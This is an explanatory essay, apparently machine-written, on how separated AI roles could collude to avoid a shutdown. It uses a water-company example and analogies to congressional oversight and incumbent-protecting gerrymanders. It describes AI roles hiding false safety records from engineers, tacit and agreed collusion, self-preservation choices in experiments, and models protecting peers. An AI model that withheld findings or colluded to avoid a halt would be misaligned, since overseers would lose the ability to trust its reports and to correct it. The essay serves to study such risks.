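# Collusion among separated AI roles with a shared interest in survival

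## What are separated AI roles, and what could it mean for them to share an interest in survival?

Separated AI roles are parts of one AI system that each have their own task, inputs and measure of success. For example, one part drafts plans, another looks for faults in them, another carries out the plan that people pick, and another checks the results. This separation is meant to let the parts check each other, as auditors do in a company. But all of them stop working if people shut the system down, and this shared interest in survival may outweigh their rivalry.

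Suppose a water company uses a system of this kind to maintain its pumps and valves. The auditing part discovers that the part that carries out the work has recorded forty valve inspections that never took place. Under company rules, when safety records are false, engineers switch the whole system off, look for the cause, and quite possibly buy a different system. So if the auditor reports the false records, it will be switched off and may be replaced, even though it did its job correctly. If it doesn't report them, it will keep running.

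The engineers here are the *overseer*, the people outside the system who can stop, replace or retrain it. A *halt* is their decision to do any of these to the whole system. A role's *stake* is what it would lose in a halt, by its own measure of success. When every role has a stake, the roles have a *shared survival interest*, even if they differ in other ways. The danger for the company is that this leads to *collusion*, in which roles act together, with or without an agreement, to withhold information from the overseer that their tasks require them to reveal.

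### The open agency

Eric Drexler, who developed the idea at Oxford University, calls a system of separated roles an "open agency", in contrast to a single agent that plans and acts on its own. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) splits a large undertaking into four tasks. Generative models compete to propose and criticise plans. People choose among the plans, with advice from AI systems that compete to point out problems. Specialised agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, on a budget and a schedule. Other systems monitor spending, milestones and compliance with the rules, and report to people, who can then revise the plan.

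Separating the roles should produce checks because it forces agents to reveal information. A single agent that planned, acted and graded its own work could keep a bad plan inside its own reasoning. In an open agency, the proposer has to present its plan in a form that critics and people can read, and the agents that execute it have limited authority and resources, however capable they are.

Having more critics also helps. Drexler (2019) points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* that any one of several diverse critics could spoil a deception, so a deception succeeds only if all of them stay silent. In a toy example, three critics each catch a given fault 60 percent of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it about 6 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

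That result depends on the critics' misses being independent. An open agency is defined by its roles and the relationships between them, not by which models fill those roles. If one large model filled all of them, the critics' misses would tend to coincide and the 6 percent would rise back towards 40. This is why Drexler asks for diverse systems, along with other conditions that make collusion harder. *The Resource Frame* (2026), a later Drexler essay, claims only that the structure reduces some risks and leaves others unchanged. It also takes human organisations as its model. Companies and ministries do separate planning from auditing, but they are also notoriously good at protecting themselves as wholes.

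The water company's system has four roles:

- The **proposer** drafts a maintenance plan each week from sensor readings and the budget. Its measure of success is the number of plans that the engineers adopt.
- The **critic** reads each draft and scores for every fault that the engineers confirm.
- The **executor** issues the work orders, adjusts the pumps and keeps the records. It scores for jobs finished on time and within budget.
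- The **auditor** compares the executor's records with sensor data and invoices, and scores for every discrepancy that the engineers confirm.

The engineers pick the plans, read the reports and control the off switch. The design creates rivalry because the critic gains from the proposer's mistakes and the auditor gains from the executor's, but all four roles score only while the system runs.

The best-known statement of the theory behind setting offices against each other is *The Federalist 51* (1788), an essay defending the proposed United States constitution. Historians generally credit it to James Madison, though Alexander Hamilton also claimed it. Madison argues that written rules will not keep a legislature or a president within their limits, so the internal structure of the government has to. Each department needs a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible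 in appointing the members of the others, and should not depend on them for their pay. Each also needs the legal means to resist the others and a personal motive for using them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", which requires tying the officeholder's own interest to the rights of the office. Then even a senator who cares only about being powerful will defend the Senate's powers against a president who tries to take them, and the public's protection does not depend on anyone's virtue. Madison considers all this an auxiliary precaution, secondary to the government's dependence on the people.

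An auditor rewarded for finding the executor's faults has the kind of motive Madison asks for, but the same reward gives it something to lose if its role is shut down. Madison's mechanism deals with one department encroaching on another. Halting an AI system is an outside action that threatens every role at once, and the nearest thing to it in Madison's scheme is the public voting everyone out. Unlike Madison, who had to work with ambition as he found it, AI designers can decide what counts as success in each role they create.

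### What a halt ends

"Survival" is ambiguous for software, because at least four things in the water company's system might survive or fail to. An *instance* is one running copy of a model, such as the auditor checking tonight's records. The *weights* are the stored numbers from which every copy runs. The *role* is the auditing job, whichever model does it. The *deployed system* is the whole arrangement of four roles at this company. Which of these a halt affects, and how, depends on the kind of halt.

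| What happens | Tonight's instance | The weights | The role of auditor | The deployed system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineers close the system for good, and the developer still sells the model elsewhere | ends | survive | ends | ends |
| The engineers put another developer's model into all four roles | ends | survive elsewhere | survives | survives, with new parts |
| The developer retrains the model, and the engineers restart the system | ends | change | survives | survives |
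| The engineers close the system, and the developer deletes every copy of the model | ends | end | ends | ends |

The instance ends in every row, but that may matter less than it seems. If the auditor starts each night with an empty memory, tonight's instance ends in the morning anyway, and a halt would end it only a few hours early.

At least one developer already does something close to closing a service while keeping the weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It did so partly for safety, because some Claude models had taken harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement. Retirement doesn't always end access to a model, either. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus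 3* says that the model was retired on 5 January 2026 but that paying users can still talk to it.

Whether a promise like this would change how a model behaves when a halt is coming depends on which of the four things its behaviour protects. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) work through the possibilities in *How to Count AIs*. If all the running copies of a model pursue the same goals, closing one conversation doesn't set those goals back, because the other copies keep pursuing them. If each conversation has its own goals, closing it is a real shutdown, and archiving the weights does nothing for those goals. They also identify *indexical* goals, which count as achieved only if the agent itself achieves them. A person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro doesn't fulfil that ambition when a friend climbs it. Similarly, an auditor whose goal is for somebody to catch false inspections loses nothing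 when a better auditor takes over, but one whose goal is to catch them itself can no longer achieve it.

Some experimental evidence suggests that these distinctions change what models do, or at least what they choose in hypothetical scenarios. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) took five models with publicly available weights and trained versions of each on 1,200 short dialogues about what the model's "I" refers to. One version learned that it was its weights. Others learned that they were the running instance, the model family, the goal or the preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes or value judgments. The researchers then asked the models to approve or reject a maintainer's proposal to end one of these five things. Versions that identified with their weights rejected deletion of the weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models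 did. The corresponding increase was 52 points for the running instance and only 8 for the goal. Trained versions mostly became less likely to reject proposals to end the things they had not learned to identify with.

In a second test, the maintainer wanted to shut down the model's deployment, delete its weights and give the work to a replacement. Versions that identified with their weights approved 74 percent of the time when the replacement was an identical copy, and 18 percent when it was an unrelated model. Versions that identified with the running instance rarely approved in either case (11 and 5 percent).

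These are multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, and a model that picks "reject" has not resisted anything. The five self-descriptions also did not include a role in a larger system, which matters most at the water company, although the goal is close to it. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with a single general urge to survive. Two versions that differed only by 1,200 dialogues treated the same event differently, one as a loss and the other as a minor matter.

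Whether the four roles share an interest in survival depends on what the halt threatens as well as on the roles themselves. Suppose one model fills all four roles and its behaviour protects only the weights. Closing the system then threatens nothing it protects, as long as the developer keeps a copy, and the auditor can report freely. If each role's behaviour instead protects its own place in this deployment, closing the system threatens all four, and they share an interest in preventing it even if they don't value each other. The roles might also have exactly the same goals. Arbel and colleagues would count agents by their goals rather than their copies, so the four roles might then be a single agent.

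### Stakes without feelings

A stake, as defined above, is a fact about scoring, so a model can have one without feeling anything. If the auditor's score is the total number of confirmed discrepancies over a year, a halt in March lowers it. We can only tell whether the model in the auditor's role *acts* on that fact by observing its behaviour.

Writers with quite different interests make roughly this separation. Arbel and colleagues treat AI systems as goal-seeking agents because doing so predicts and helps to shape what the systems do. They take no position on consciousness, and neither do Hao and Ho. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes "quasi-agents" with "quasi-desires" and ties them to the thread of a conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. A quasi-desire to continue, if there is one, would then be tied much more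 closely to the instance than to the weights. Models do sometimes act as if they had a stake in what happens, even to other models. In tests for *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), some of the misaligned behaviour served to protect another model.

Drexler gives the best reason to doubt that AI systems seek survival by default. Evolution kept the organisms that lived long enough to reproduce, so a drive to survive underlies everything else they do. Training keeps the settings that do well at a task, and the system's own persistence is not part of that task. *The Resource Frame* gives the example of a system trained to win a game, which nothing in its training makes "want" to play often, or at all. By the same reasoning, an auditor that has learned to judge one night's records well has no reason to value the next night's. Drexler accepts that survival-seeking behaviour can arise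 in other ways. Models learn from vast amounts of text by and about people who want to live and to hold on to power, and designers can build in lasting goals, on purpose or by accident. He regards these as specific causes with specific remedies.

This seems right, and it removes the presumption that any capable system will protect itself. It helps less once designers score a role over the long run, which they have ordinary reasons to do. Some faults in a maintenance plan show up only months later, so a critic scored week by week would never get credit for catching them. Drexler observes that the best way for software to avoid being discarded is to be useful and not disrupt its own operation. These two aims nearly always agree for the proposer and the executor, but they can conflict for an auditor, which is sometimes most useful when it sends the report that shuts everything down.

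### Collusion and honest error

The engineers at the water company have heard nothing about the forty inspections. One possible reason is that the executor wrote in the shared work log that the auditor should skip the valve records this month, and the auditor went along with it. This would be *agreed collusion*, which needs a channel between the roles and usually leaves a trace there, though perhaps not one that a person would recognise.

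But there may never have been a note. The auditor can work out from the company's rule that a report leads to a halt. So can the critic, which has noticed that next week's plan relies on inspections that nobody carried out. Each stays silent because silence gives a better result by its own measure, and neither has to know that the other has noticed anything. This is *tacit collusion*, which leaves no message for the engineers to find.

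The critic and the auditor may also have missed the false record. If both run from the same weights, they probably have the same blind spots, so a false record that looks plausible to one will look plausible to the other. This *shared error* can do as much damage as the other two cases, but it is not collusion, because none of the roles is hiding anything.

In all of these cases, the engineers see an empty report. One way to tell the cases apart is for the company to announce that a false record will from now on lead only to a correction, and then plant one. An auditor that had been missing such records will still miss them, while one that had been hiding them no longer has a reason to. (This assumes that the model believes the announcement and does not recognise the planted record as a test.) The right fix also depends on the cause. Closing the shared log stops the note, and using different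 models for different roles makes it less likely that both have the same blind spot. Neither does much about tacit collusion, because each role decides independently to stay silent.

Some cases fall in between. Suppose an auditor went through many halts during training, mostly after it had looked closely at valve records, and now samples fewer of those records. It has found nothing this month, so it has no findings to hide. But it looks less closely because doing so used to lead to a halt, which is a good reason to classify this as tacit collusion. The company's test might well miss it, since a habit learned in training may not change when the company changes its rule.

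## Why does party loyalty override rivalry between branches of government?

Committees of the United States Congress can investigate the president's administration by demanding documents and summoning officials for public questioning. How much they investigate depends heavily on party, although Madison expected members of Congress to use their powers to defend their branch against any president. The majority party in each chamber chairs that chamber's committees and so largely decides what they investigate. Committees tend to leave the administration alone under *unified government*, when the same party holds the chamber and the presidency, and to investigate it more under *divided government*, when different parties hold them.

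The usual explanation is that members of Congress partly share the electoral fortunes of a president from their own party. They may therefore lose their seats if an investigation hurts the president, much as a report on the forty false inspections could end the water company's auditor along with the executor.

### How parties tie officials together

The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes make this argument in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006). They accept that officials are ambitious, but they doubt Madison's next step, that ambitious officials will defend their branch's powers because those powers are also their own.

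A senator may want to win re-election, change policy or become president. A stronger Senate doesn't necessarily help with any of these, so ambition only sometimes gives senators a reason to defend it. Few voters would pick a senator for having defended the Senate's right to approve treaties, for example, and many would object if the defence got in the way of a policy they liked.

Parties give some senators a reason to side with the president. The framers of the Constitution did not plan for national parties, but two formed within about a decade. Candidates for Congress and the presidency now run under the same party labels, and many voters who know little about their own representative judge by the label. Members of the president's party are therefore more likely to keep their seats when the president is popular, and some lose them when the president is disgraced. They also tend to want the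 same laws as the president, and usually need the president's signature to enact them. Members of the other party have the opposite incentives, since a scandal in the administration helps them at the next election.

Under divided government, the system works roughly as Madison described, but for a different reason. Each party controls an institution it can use against the other, so competition between the parties looks like rivalry between the branches. Under unified government, the parties still compete, but the party that would gain from an investigation lacks the votes to start one. Levinson and Pildes conclude that the United States in effect has two systems of separated powers and that elections switch the country between them. One party has controlled the government more often than not since 1832, according to NYU Law Magazine's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, so the system with weaker checks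 between branches has been the more common one.

The failure can also spread to the courts. Judges usually uphold a presidential action if Congress has authorised it, or at least has not objected. In 2004, the Supreme Court ruled that a 2001 vote authorising military force was enough to justify military detentions. That reasoning assumes Congress judges the president's actions independently, but under unified government the consent comes from the president's allies. The engineers at the water company would make a similar mistake if they took the auditor's silence as a sign that the valve records were sound.

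Stephen Gardbaum extends Levinson and Pildes's argument to parliamentary and mixed systems in an article whose abstract appeared on Election Law Blog. He argues that parties can unite branches that a constitution separates, and can also divide branches that it joins. For instance, a prime minister formally depends on a majority in parliament, but if that majority is a coalition, its smaller party may have good reasons to expose the larger one. Cass Sunstein praised Levinson and Pildes's paper but told NYU Law Magazine that its thesis might be overstated in places, citing Arlen Specter, a Republican committee chairman who tried to protect the powers of Congress under a Republican president. Specter had no notable success, however, as one would expect if most of a majority party prefers to protect its president.

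### Counting investigations

Political scientists Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler compiled the longest record of how Congress has investigated the executive branch. In a summary for Good Authority, a political science website, they report identifying every such investigation from 1898 to 2014. The hearings took up nearly 12,000 days, or about 32 years of daily hearings.

A count like this depends on what qualifies as an investigation. In *Investigating the President*, Kriner and Schickler (2014) describe their count for a shorter period, 1953 to 2006. They searched the published abstracts of hearings for any that involved an executive official or agency and contained a word suggesting misconduct. Coders then read the summaries and kept only the 3,507 hearings with a specific allegation of abuse or misconduct. The count excludes another 9,761 hearings that criticised or reviewed the executive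 without alleging misconduct.

They measured activity in days because people disagree about where one investigation ends and the next begins. The inquiries into Whitewater, a property investment of Bill and Hillary Clinton, could be counted as one investigation that ended in impeachment or as several. Counting days avoids that argument, but it gives a superficial hearing the same weight as a thorough one.

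Since 1898, Congress has investigated more when the other party held the White House, and the gap was wider when the parties were more polarised. From 1898 to 1936, they were deeply polarised, and majorities routinely ignored calls for serious investigations of their own presidents. From 1937 to 1980, Southern Democrats often voted with Republicans, and Congress regularly investigated alleged misconduct even under unified government. Polarisation has risen since 1981, and investigations under unified government have become rare again.

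The exceptions in the middle period include three Democrats who investigated Democratic administrations. Martin Dies and Howard Smith led hostile investigations of agencies that Franklin Roosevelt's administration had set up or expanded. J. William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, led similar investigations of Lyndon Johnson's policies in Vietnam and the Dominican Republic. All three disagreed with the president about policy. They also had much less of a stake in his success, because they came from Southern states where Democrats had long won almost every election, and a drop in his popularity was unlikely to cost them their seats.

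For a member with a less secure seat, the danger is real. Kriner and Schickler found that the president's approval rating fell when Congress held more days of investigative hearings. Because unpopular presidents also attract more investigations, they estimated the effect using the number of days Congress was in session each month, which affects how many hearings it can hold but should not by itself change anyone's opinion of the president. They also ran a survey experiment in which a charge of misconduct did more damage when it was attributed to a congressional committee than when it was not. Routine oversight hearings had no measurable effect on approval. A committee chair can therefore review a friendly administration's work quite safely, as long as nobody alleges misconduct.

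An investigation can also exist on paper and do very little. Writing early in Donald Trump's first term, Kriner and Schickler pointed to the inquiries into Russian interference in the 2016 election. Devin Nunes, the Republican leading the House inquiry, had met secretly with the White House to share intelligence. The Senate committee had until very recently employed no full-time staff on the subject. (It did better later, and published a five-volume report under Republican chairmen.)

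Other counts mostly find an effect in the same direction, but they differ on where it appears. LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond* (2014) reports that the political scientists David Parker and Matthew Dull found that divided government brought more frequent and longer investigations in the House but not in the Senate. Brookings (2021), a research institute, likewise describes Kriner and Schickler's result as one about House committees. Elections may explain the difference between the chambers, since House members face voters every two years and senators every six. But House rules also give the majority tighter control, which could explain it instead.

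David Mayhew, who pioneered this kind of counting in 1991, found little difference between unified and divided government. He counted only investigations that made the front page of the *New York Times* on at least 20 days, so his result may reflect famous scandals more than everyday scrutiny. He studied 1946 to 1990, and most of those years fall in the less polarised period, when Kriner and Schickler also found that parties investigated their own presidents, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

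The kind of committee also matters. *Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse* (2013), a study of House investigations from 1947 to 2004, found fewer of them under unified government and fewer by "distributive" committees, which mainly direct benefits to members' home districts. A member whose voters depend on an agency's money has a reason not to expose the agency, whichever party runs it.

### What changed when voters began to elect senators

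None of these counts can fully distinguish members who leave their own president alone for fear of losing an election from those who think the president is doing a good job. A better test would change how legislators keep their seats without changing their powers. The Seventeenth Amendment came close to doing that in 1913, when it let voters choose United States senators. State legislatures had chosen senators until then, while voters had always elected the House.

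In *Congressional Investigations and the Electoral Connection*, Lowande and Peck (2015) treat the amendment as a natural experiment, with the House as the comparison. They used congressional documents and older histories to identify 353 investigations of alleged wrongdoing or gross inefficiency in the executive branch between 1789 and 1927. For each government department and year, they recorded whether each chamber had opened an investigation. They adjust their estimates for federal spending, the share of civil servants hired on merit, the time since the department's last investigation and lasting differences between departments.

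The table gives the number of percentage points that divided government added to the chance of an investigation.

| Chamber and starting year of the data | Before the amendment | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, from 1791 | 1 | 23 |
| House, from 1791 | 5 | 26 |
| Senate, from 1893 | −4 | 23 |
| House, from 1893 | 13 | 26 |

The Senate figures fit the theory well. Having a president from the other party made no detectable difference to the Senate before 1913 and a large difference afterwards. The House figures are a problem for the theory, because the effect there rose by almost as much even though nothing about House elections had changed. In the data starting in 1791, it rose by 21 points in the House and 22 in the Senate.

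Lowande and Peck attribute most of the House's rise to the unequal lengths of the two periods. The earlier one includes decades when Congress rarely investigated anyone, so divided government could make little difference. When they start in 1893 instead, the Senate effect rises by 27 points and the House effect by 13, and they report a similar pattern with other starting years. In the published version, Lowande and Peck (2017) find a dramatic increase in the Senate and little evidence of one in the House. They also suggest in the draft that House members may have investigated more to avoid being overshadowed by the Senate. If so, the House was not a clean comparison, because the amendment had changed its behaviour too.

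A more serious limitation is that the data contain only one Congress after the amendment in which the Senate and the president belonged to different parties, that of 1919 to 1921, when a Republican Senate faced Woodrow Wilson just after the First World War. Anything else unusual about those two years, such as hurried wartime contracts, could look like an effect of the amendment. When Lowande and Peck counted investigations per year rather than department by department, divided government added 0.28 of a Senate investigation before the amendment and 0.40 after it, but neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero.

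The study offers some support for the electoral explanation, but much less than the jump from 1 to 23 suggests. It is useful here because it comes close to isolating the effect of a stake. The Senate was the same institution before and after 1913, with the same reasons to resent an overbearing president. If its members investigated differently afterwards, the most likely reason is that they now had to impress different people to keep their jobs.

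However, this evidence is more about attacking opponents than protecting allies. Congress can investigate more under divided government than under unified government either because opponents investigate more or because allies investigate less, and direct elections gave senators a new audience for attacks on the other party's president. The collusion problem is about allies who keep quiet. Kriner and Schickler's three periods are better evidence about allies, because investigations under unified government became rarer when the parties were polarised and more common when they were not.

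### When allies do investigate

The legal scholar Gregory Elinson argues that conflict within parties can also drive conflict between branches. A party is a coalition of factions, and a faction that loses an argument in the White House may continue it through a congressional committee. Dies, Smith and Fulbright all fit this description. Party label alone is therefore a poor measure of shared interest, which depends on how much the investigator would lose if the president lost.

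An investigator may also gain enough personally to make up for the party's loss. As a senator, Harry Truman led an investigation into misuse of public funds under Roosevelt, a fellow Democrat. It gave him a reputation for honesty and helped him become Roosevelt's running mate in 1944, a promotion that depended on the administration's survival. The water company's auditor cannot gain in this way, because reporting the executor brings down the whole system.

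Party loyalty also explains some of the other apparent exceptions. Jason MacDonald and Robert McGrath found that Congress conducts more oversight early in a period of unified government, when a new president has just taken over agencies from the other party. Investigators are then mostly examining the previous president's policies, so what they find embarrasses their opponents. In 2021 and 2022, when Democrats held both Congress and the presidency, the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol by Trump's supporters remained a major subject of oversight, according to Brookings' *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era*.

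But during the same two years some Democrats also investigated how the Biden administration was carrying out its policies, and some Republicans joined them. Brookings' *Amid polarization, bipartisan oversight still exists in Congress* sees this as a sign that members took their institutional duties seriously, while noting that few high-profile issues now bring the parties together. These investigations are harder to explain by electoral interest alone. Members may have thought investigating was their job, or it may have carried little political risk, since Kriner and Schickler found that routine oversight does a president no measurable harm.

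David Fontana and Aziz Huq take that second possibility seriously in a 2018 article for the *University of Chicago Law Review*. They argue that a constitution can deliberately elicit institutional loyalty, so it doesn't have to rely on whatever loyalty officials bring with them. The old seniority system in Congress shows how a rule might help. For much of the twentieth century, committee chairs usually got their posts by length of service, so party leaders could not easily remove one who investigated the president. The rule made it less risky for chairs to act on loyalty to Congress, although it didn't create that loyalty.

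Levinson and Pildes instead propose giving the minority party more power to investigate during unified government. The minority already wants to investigate, so no one has to become more loyal to Congress. Rapallo (2026) takes up the same question for Trump's second term and maps the investigative tools that minority members already have, which scholars had written little about. Winning a majority still makes a large difference. After the midterm elections of November 2026, the legal blog Inside Political Law predicted that the House Armed Services Committee would open significantly more investigations in the new Congress than in recent years.

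Even a willing investigator needs access to information. Social Science Space's *What Is Happening with U.S. Right Now* (2021) describes a later book chapter in which Kriner and Schickler ask whether polarisation and Trump have broken Congress's investigative check on the president. They warn that Trump's obstruction of Congress could shift the balance of power between the branches for years. An opposition majority has a strong motive to investigate, but that achieves little if the administration can withhold documents until the next election.

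### From branches to AI roles

A check tends to fail when the checker's fortunes depend more on the official being checked than on the checker's own office, even if the checker is formally independent. Senators have their own elections, staff and legal powers, and the president cannot dismiss them, yet many still protect a president whose fall would hurt them.

The water company's rule creates a similar dependence. If the engineers switch off all four roles because of one false record, they are holding every role responsible for what one of them did, roughly as voters do with the members of a party.

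The comparison is weak in other respects, mainly because no electorate or party selects AI roles. Elections fill Congress with people who are unusually attentive to their own political survival, because those who don't much want office rarely run and those who are bad at keeping a seat soon lose it. An AI auditor is chosen by a designer and may have learned nothing about how a halt would affect its score, while any member of Congress knows what a scandal can do to an election. Party leaders can also punish a disloyal member by withholding campaign money or a committee seat, but the four AI roles have no leader with that kind of power.

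Even under unified government, though, Congress contains a minority party that would gain if the administration fell and that may win the next election. The water company has no such opposition to take over the audit, because none of its roles gains from a halt.

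## How do rival politicians cooperate to keep their seats?

Nearly all politicians, whatever their party, want to stay in office. This shared interest sometimes leads rivals who fight over taxes and abortion to agree on election rules that make every sitting member harder to remove. This is called *incumbency protection* (an incumbent is whoever holds the office now). It hurts challengers and any voters who want a change.

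As Levinson and Pildes describe it, party loyalty unites officials on the same side, so the other side still has a reason to expose them. When officials on both sides cooperate to protect their seats, nobody in office has that reason. The water company's system looks more like the second case, since its critic and proposer are real opponents but both need the system to keep running. The engineers could watch them argue about pump schedules every week and learn very little about whether either would report something that led to a halt.

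### Parties as a cartel

In *Politics as Markets* (1998), the law professors Samuel Issacharoff and Richard Pildes compared elections to a market in which the existing firms also write the rules for newcomers. In *Majoritarianism and Minoritarianism in the Law of Democracy* (2024), they explain that they borrowed the idea of a "lockup" from corporate law, where a company's managers might give a favoured buyer such good terms that other bidders stay away. Officeholders can do something similar by making it hard to run against them, for example by demanding thousands of signatures before a new party can appear on the ballot. Issacharoff and Pildes wanted courts to ask whether elections were still open to competition, as antitrust courts do with markets.

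Issacharoff's *Gerrymandering and Political Cartels* (2002) applies the idea of a cartel to electoral districts, which most state legislatures redraw every ten years, after the census. Firms form a cartel when they agree not to compete, for example by each keeping to its own territory. Two parties can divide a state in the same way, giving each a set of districts that the other has no hope of winning. Antitrust law bans firms from dividing up territory, whether or not customers paid more as a result. Issacharoff wanted an equally strict rule for districts, which, as Kang (2007) notes, would strike down any map drawn by elected officials.

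The political scientists Katz and Mair (1995), writing mainly about Western Europe, describe a different mechanism in *Changing Models of Party Organization and Party Democracy*. Party membership had failed to keep up with the growth of electorates and the cost of campaigns, so parties turned to public subsidies and state-regulated broadcasting. As lawmakers, they set the rules for both. Subsidies often depended on past election results, which helped existing parties and held back new ones.

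A party that lived on its members' fees could lose an election and carry on as before, but one that relied on public money might not survive being cut off. Every party therefore had a reason to make sure that losers kept their share of that money. Katz and Mair point out that this was possible because "all of the parties can survive together", although only one policy can be in force at a time. In Ireland and the United Kingdom, opposition parties received larger subsidies than governing ones. Politicians also came to see their opponents as fellow professionals who wanted the same job security.

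Katz and Mair call the result a *cartel party*. Such parties still compete, but less fiercely, because they lose less when defeated. The water company's critic is in a similar position. If the engineers reject one of its objections, it doesn't earn a point for it, but it is back the following week.

Katz and Mair offered their model as an ideal type that real parties fit more or less closely, and they only estimated which countries had come closest to it. One of their examples, American electoral maps that protect incumbents of both parties, has effects that are easier to count.

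### What a shared map offers each side

Gerrymandering means drawing districts for political advantage. *The Constitution and Political Competition* (Pildes, 2006) distinguishes a *partisan* gerrymander, in which one party takes as many seats as it can, from a *bipartisan* or "sweetheart" gerrymander, in which both parties protect as many incumbents as possible.

Suppose a state has four districts of 100 voters each, and its 400 voters are split evenly between the Orange and Green parties. Orange controls the legislature and can draw any map. The table compares three maps in an ordinary year and in years when 12 voters in every district switch parties.

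| Map | Orange votes in each district | Orange seats in an ordinary year | If 12 per district switch to Green | If 12 per district switch to Orange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 50, 50, 50, 50 | anywhere from 0 to 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Bipartisan | 70, 70, 30, 30 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Partisan | 60, 60, 60, 20 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The partisan map normally gives Orange an extra seat, but it spreads Orange's voters so thinly that the party loses every seat in a bad year. Under the bipartisan map, Orange goes without the extra seat, but no incumbent loses in any of these years. An Orange politician who cares most about the party's total may choose the partisan map, but one who cares most about keeping a particular seat has a good reason to choose the bipartisan map, as does every Green incumbent.

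### California's map of 2001

In July 2001, the Los Angeles Times article *Democrats Rule the Redistricting Roost in California* reported that Democrats controlled both the state's legislature and its governorship, and so might be tempted to draw as many Democratic seats as possible. Instead, they agreed with the Republicans on boundaries that kept the existing balance. According to the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, Democrats decided that a few more seats were not worth the risk of intervention by the Justice Department, which Republicans then controlled.

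Individual members had a simpler motive, which was to keep their seats. Loretta Sanchez, a Democratic congresswoman, told a newspaper that 30 of the state's 32 Democratic incumbents in Congress had each paid $20,000 to Michael Berman, the consultant drawing the districts. "Twenty thousand is nothing to keep your seat," Sanchez said. The fee was about 1 percent of the $2 million she reported spending on each campaign. Pildes, who quotes the interview, treats it as proof of self-dealing. The interview is strong evidence of what Democratic incumbents wanted from the map, but it doesn't show what the Republicans asked for in return.

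The map protected the incumbents well. In the 2002 congressional elections, no challenger in California won 40 percent of the vote. Two years later, the Republican governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, campaigned across the state for his party's candidates, but none of the 153 congressional and legislative seats at stake changed party. The Public Policy Institute of California counted seven party changes in 612 races over four election cycles, or about 1 percent. The University of Virginia's Center for Politics found that only one of the state's congressional seats changed party between 2002 and the next redistricting. Control of the House of Representatives changed twice in that period, in 2006 and 2010.

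The deal covered who could be removed from office, and the two parties' policy disputes continued much as before. In 2008, PPIC found that the 2001 map had little effect on how state legislators voted on bills. Republicans remained inflexible about business regulation, and Democrats about abortion.

### Why nobody sued

Pildes points out that a bipartisan gerrymander leaves both major parties satisfied, so neither has much reason to challenge it in court. A partisan gerrymander, by contrast, harms a party that has the money and lawyers to sue.

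The Supreme Court had also made such a case hard to win. *Gaffney v. Cummings* (1973) concerned Connecticut's state legislative map. According to the Rose Institute's *Gaffney v. Cummings (1973)*, the state had openly tried to give the two major parties seats roughly in proportion to their support. A lower court struck the map down, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision six to three, holding that such a "political fairness principle" did not violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

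This test is a reasonable way to judge fairness between the two parties, but it doesn't measure whether voters can still remove anyone. The bipartisan map in the table above would pass it, because each party has half the voters and gets half the seats.

Pildes argues that *Gaffney* left room for a different challenge, because it concerned equal protection and state legislatures. The Constitution lets states regulate the "manner" of congressional elections, but he thinks that power doesn't extend to deliberately making them uncompetitive. His essay grew out of a brief that he and two colleagues filed in a Texas redistricting case, so he was arguing for one side. Courts have mostly disagreed. North Carolina's highest court, for instance, called incumbency protection a legitimate government interest in 2014. Wecht (2023), in *Incumbent Protection in Legislative Redistricting*, disputes that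 the earlier cases support this. In 2019, the Supreme Court ruled that federal courts can't decide even claims of partisan gerrymandering.

### How much difference the lines make

*In Defense of Foxes Guarding Henhouses*, the law professor Persily's (2002) reply to Issacharoff, argues that the data do not show that incumbent-protecting maps entrench legislatures, and that such maps benefit representation and government. One possible benefit in the example above is that 30 voters in each bipartisan district end up with a representative they voted against, compared with about 50 in an even district. Persily also doubted that any state could keep redistricting nonpartisan for long, even if it wanted to.

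Persily's defence also suggests that this kind of protection is hard to recognise from outside. Suppose the water company's engineers ask the four roles whether one false record should lead to a halt, and all four recommend a milder rule. The recommendation would suit every role, but it might also be good advice, since a milder rule gives the auditor less reason to hide what it finds. The engineers could not tell from the roles' agreement alone whether the advice was good or merely self-serving.

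A second reply, made in 2006 by the political scientists Alan Abramowitz, Brad Alexander and Matthew Gunning, is that redistricting did not cause the decline of competition in House elections. They blamed challengers' lack of money and changes in where people lived and how they voted, which had made many districts safe for one party.

Pildes rejects the finding by Abramowitz and his colleagues that redistricting had not made districts safer, citing Michael McDonald's criticism of their method. They compared how districts leaned before and after the lines moved, using the two-party presidential race of 1988 for 1990 and the 1992 race for 1992. The independent Ross Perot took 18.9 percent of the vote in 1992, so some of the change they measured came from his candidacy. With more comparable baselines, redistricting did appear to have reduced competition.

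Gary Jacobson, a leading analyst of congressional elections, moved partway towards Abramowitz's view. After the 2002 elections, when challengers across the country defeated only four House incumbents, he called redistricting a major reason. By 2006, he thought increasingly consistent party voting mattered more, though he still saw redistricting as one clear source of the decline.

Pildes also compares House races with races for governor and senator, where nobody can redraw the boundaries. In 2002, about half of those statewide races ended with a margin under ten points, compared with one in eleven House races. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of redistricting, because a state usually contains a more even mix of voters than a fairly drawn district does.

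### What independent commissions changed

California offers a better comparison, because its voters passed ballot measures in 2008 and 2010 that moved the power to draw districts from the legislature to an independent commission of citizens. The commission had no information about where incumbents lived. Its first draft map put 32 of 112 Democratic incumbents and 13 of 61 Republican incumbents into a district with another incumbent of their own party.

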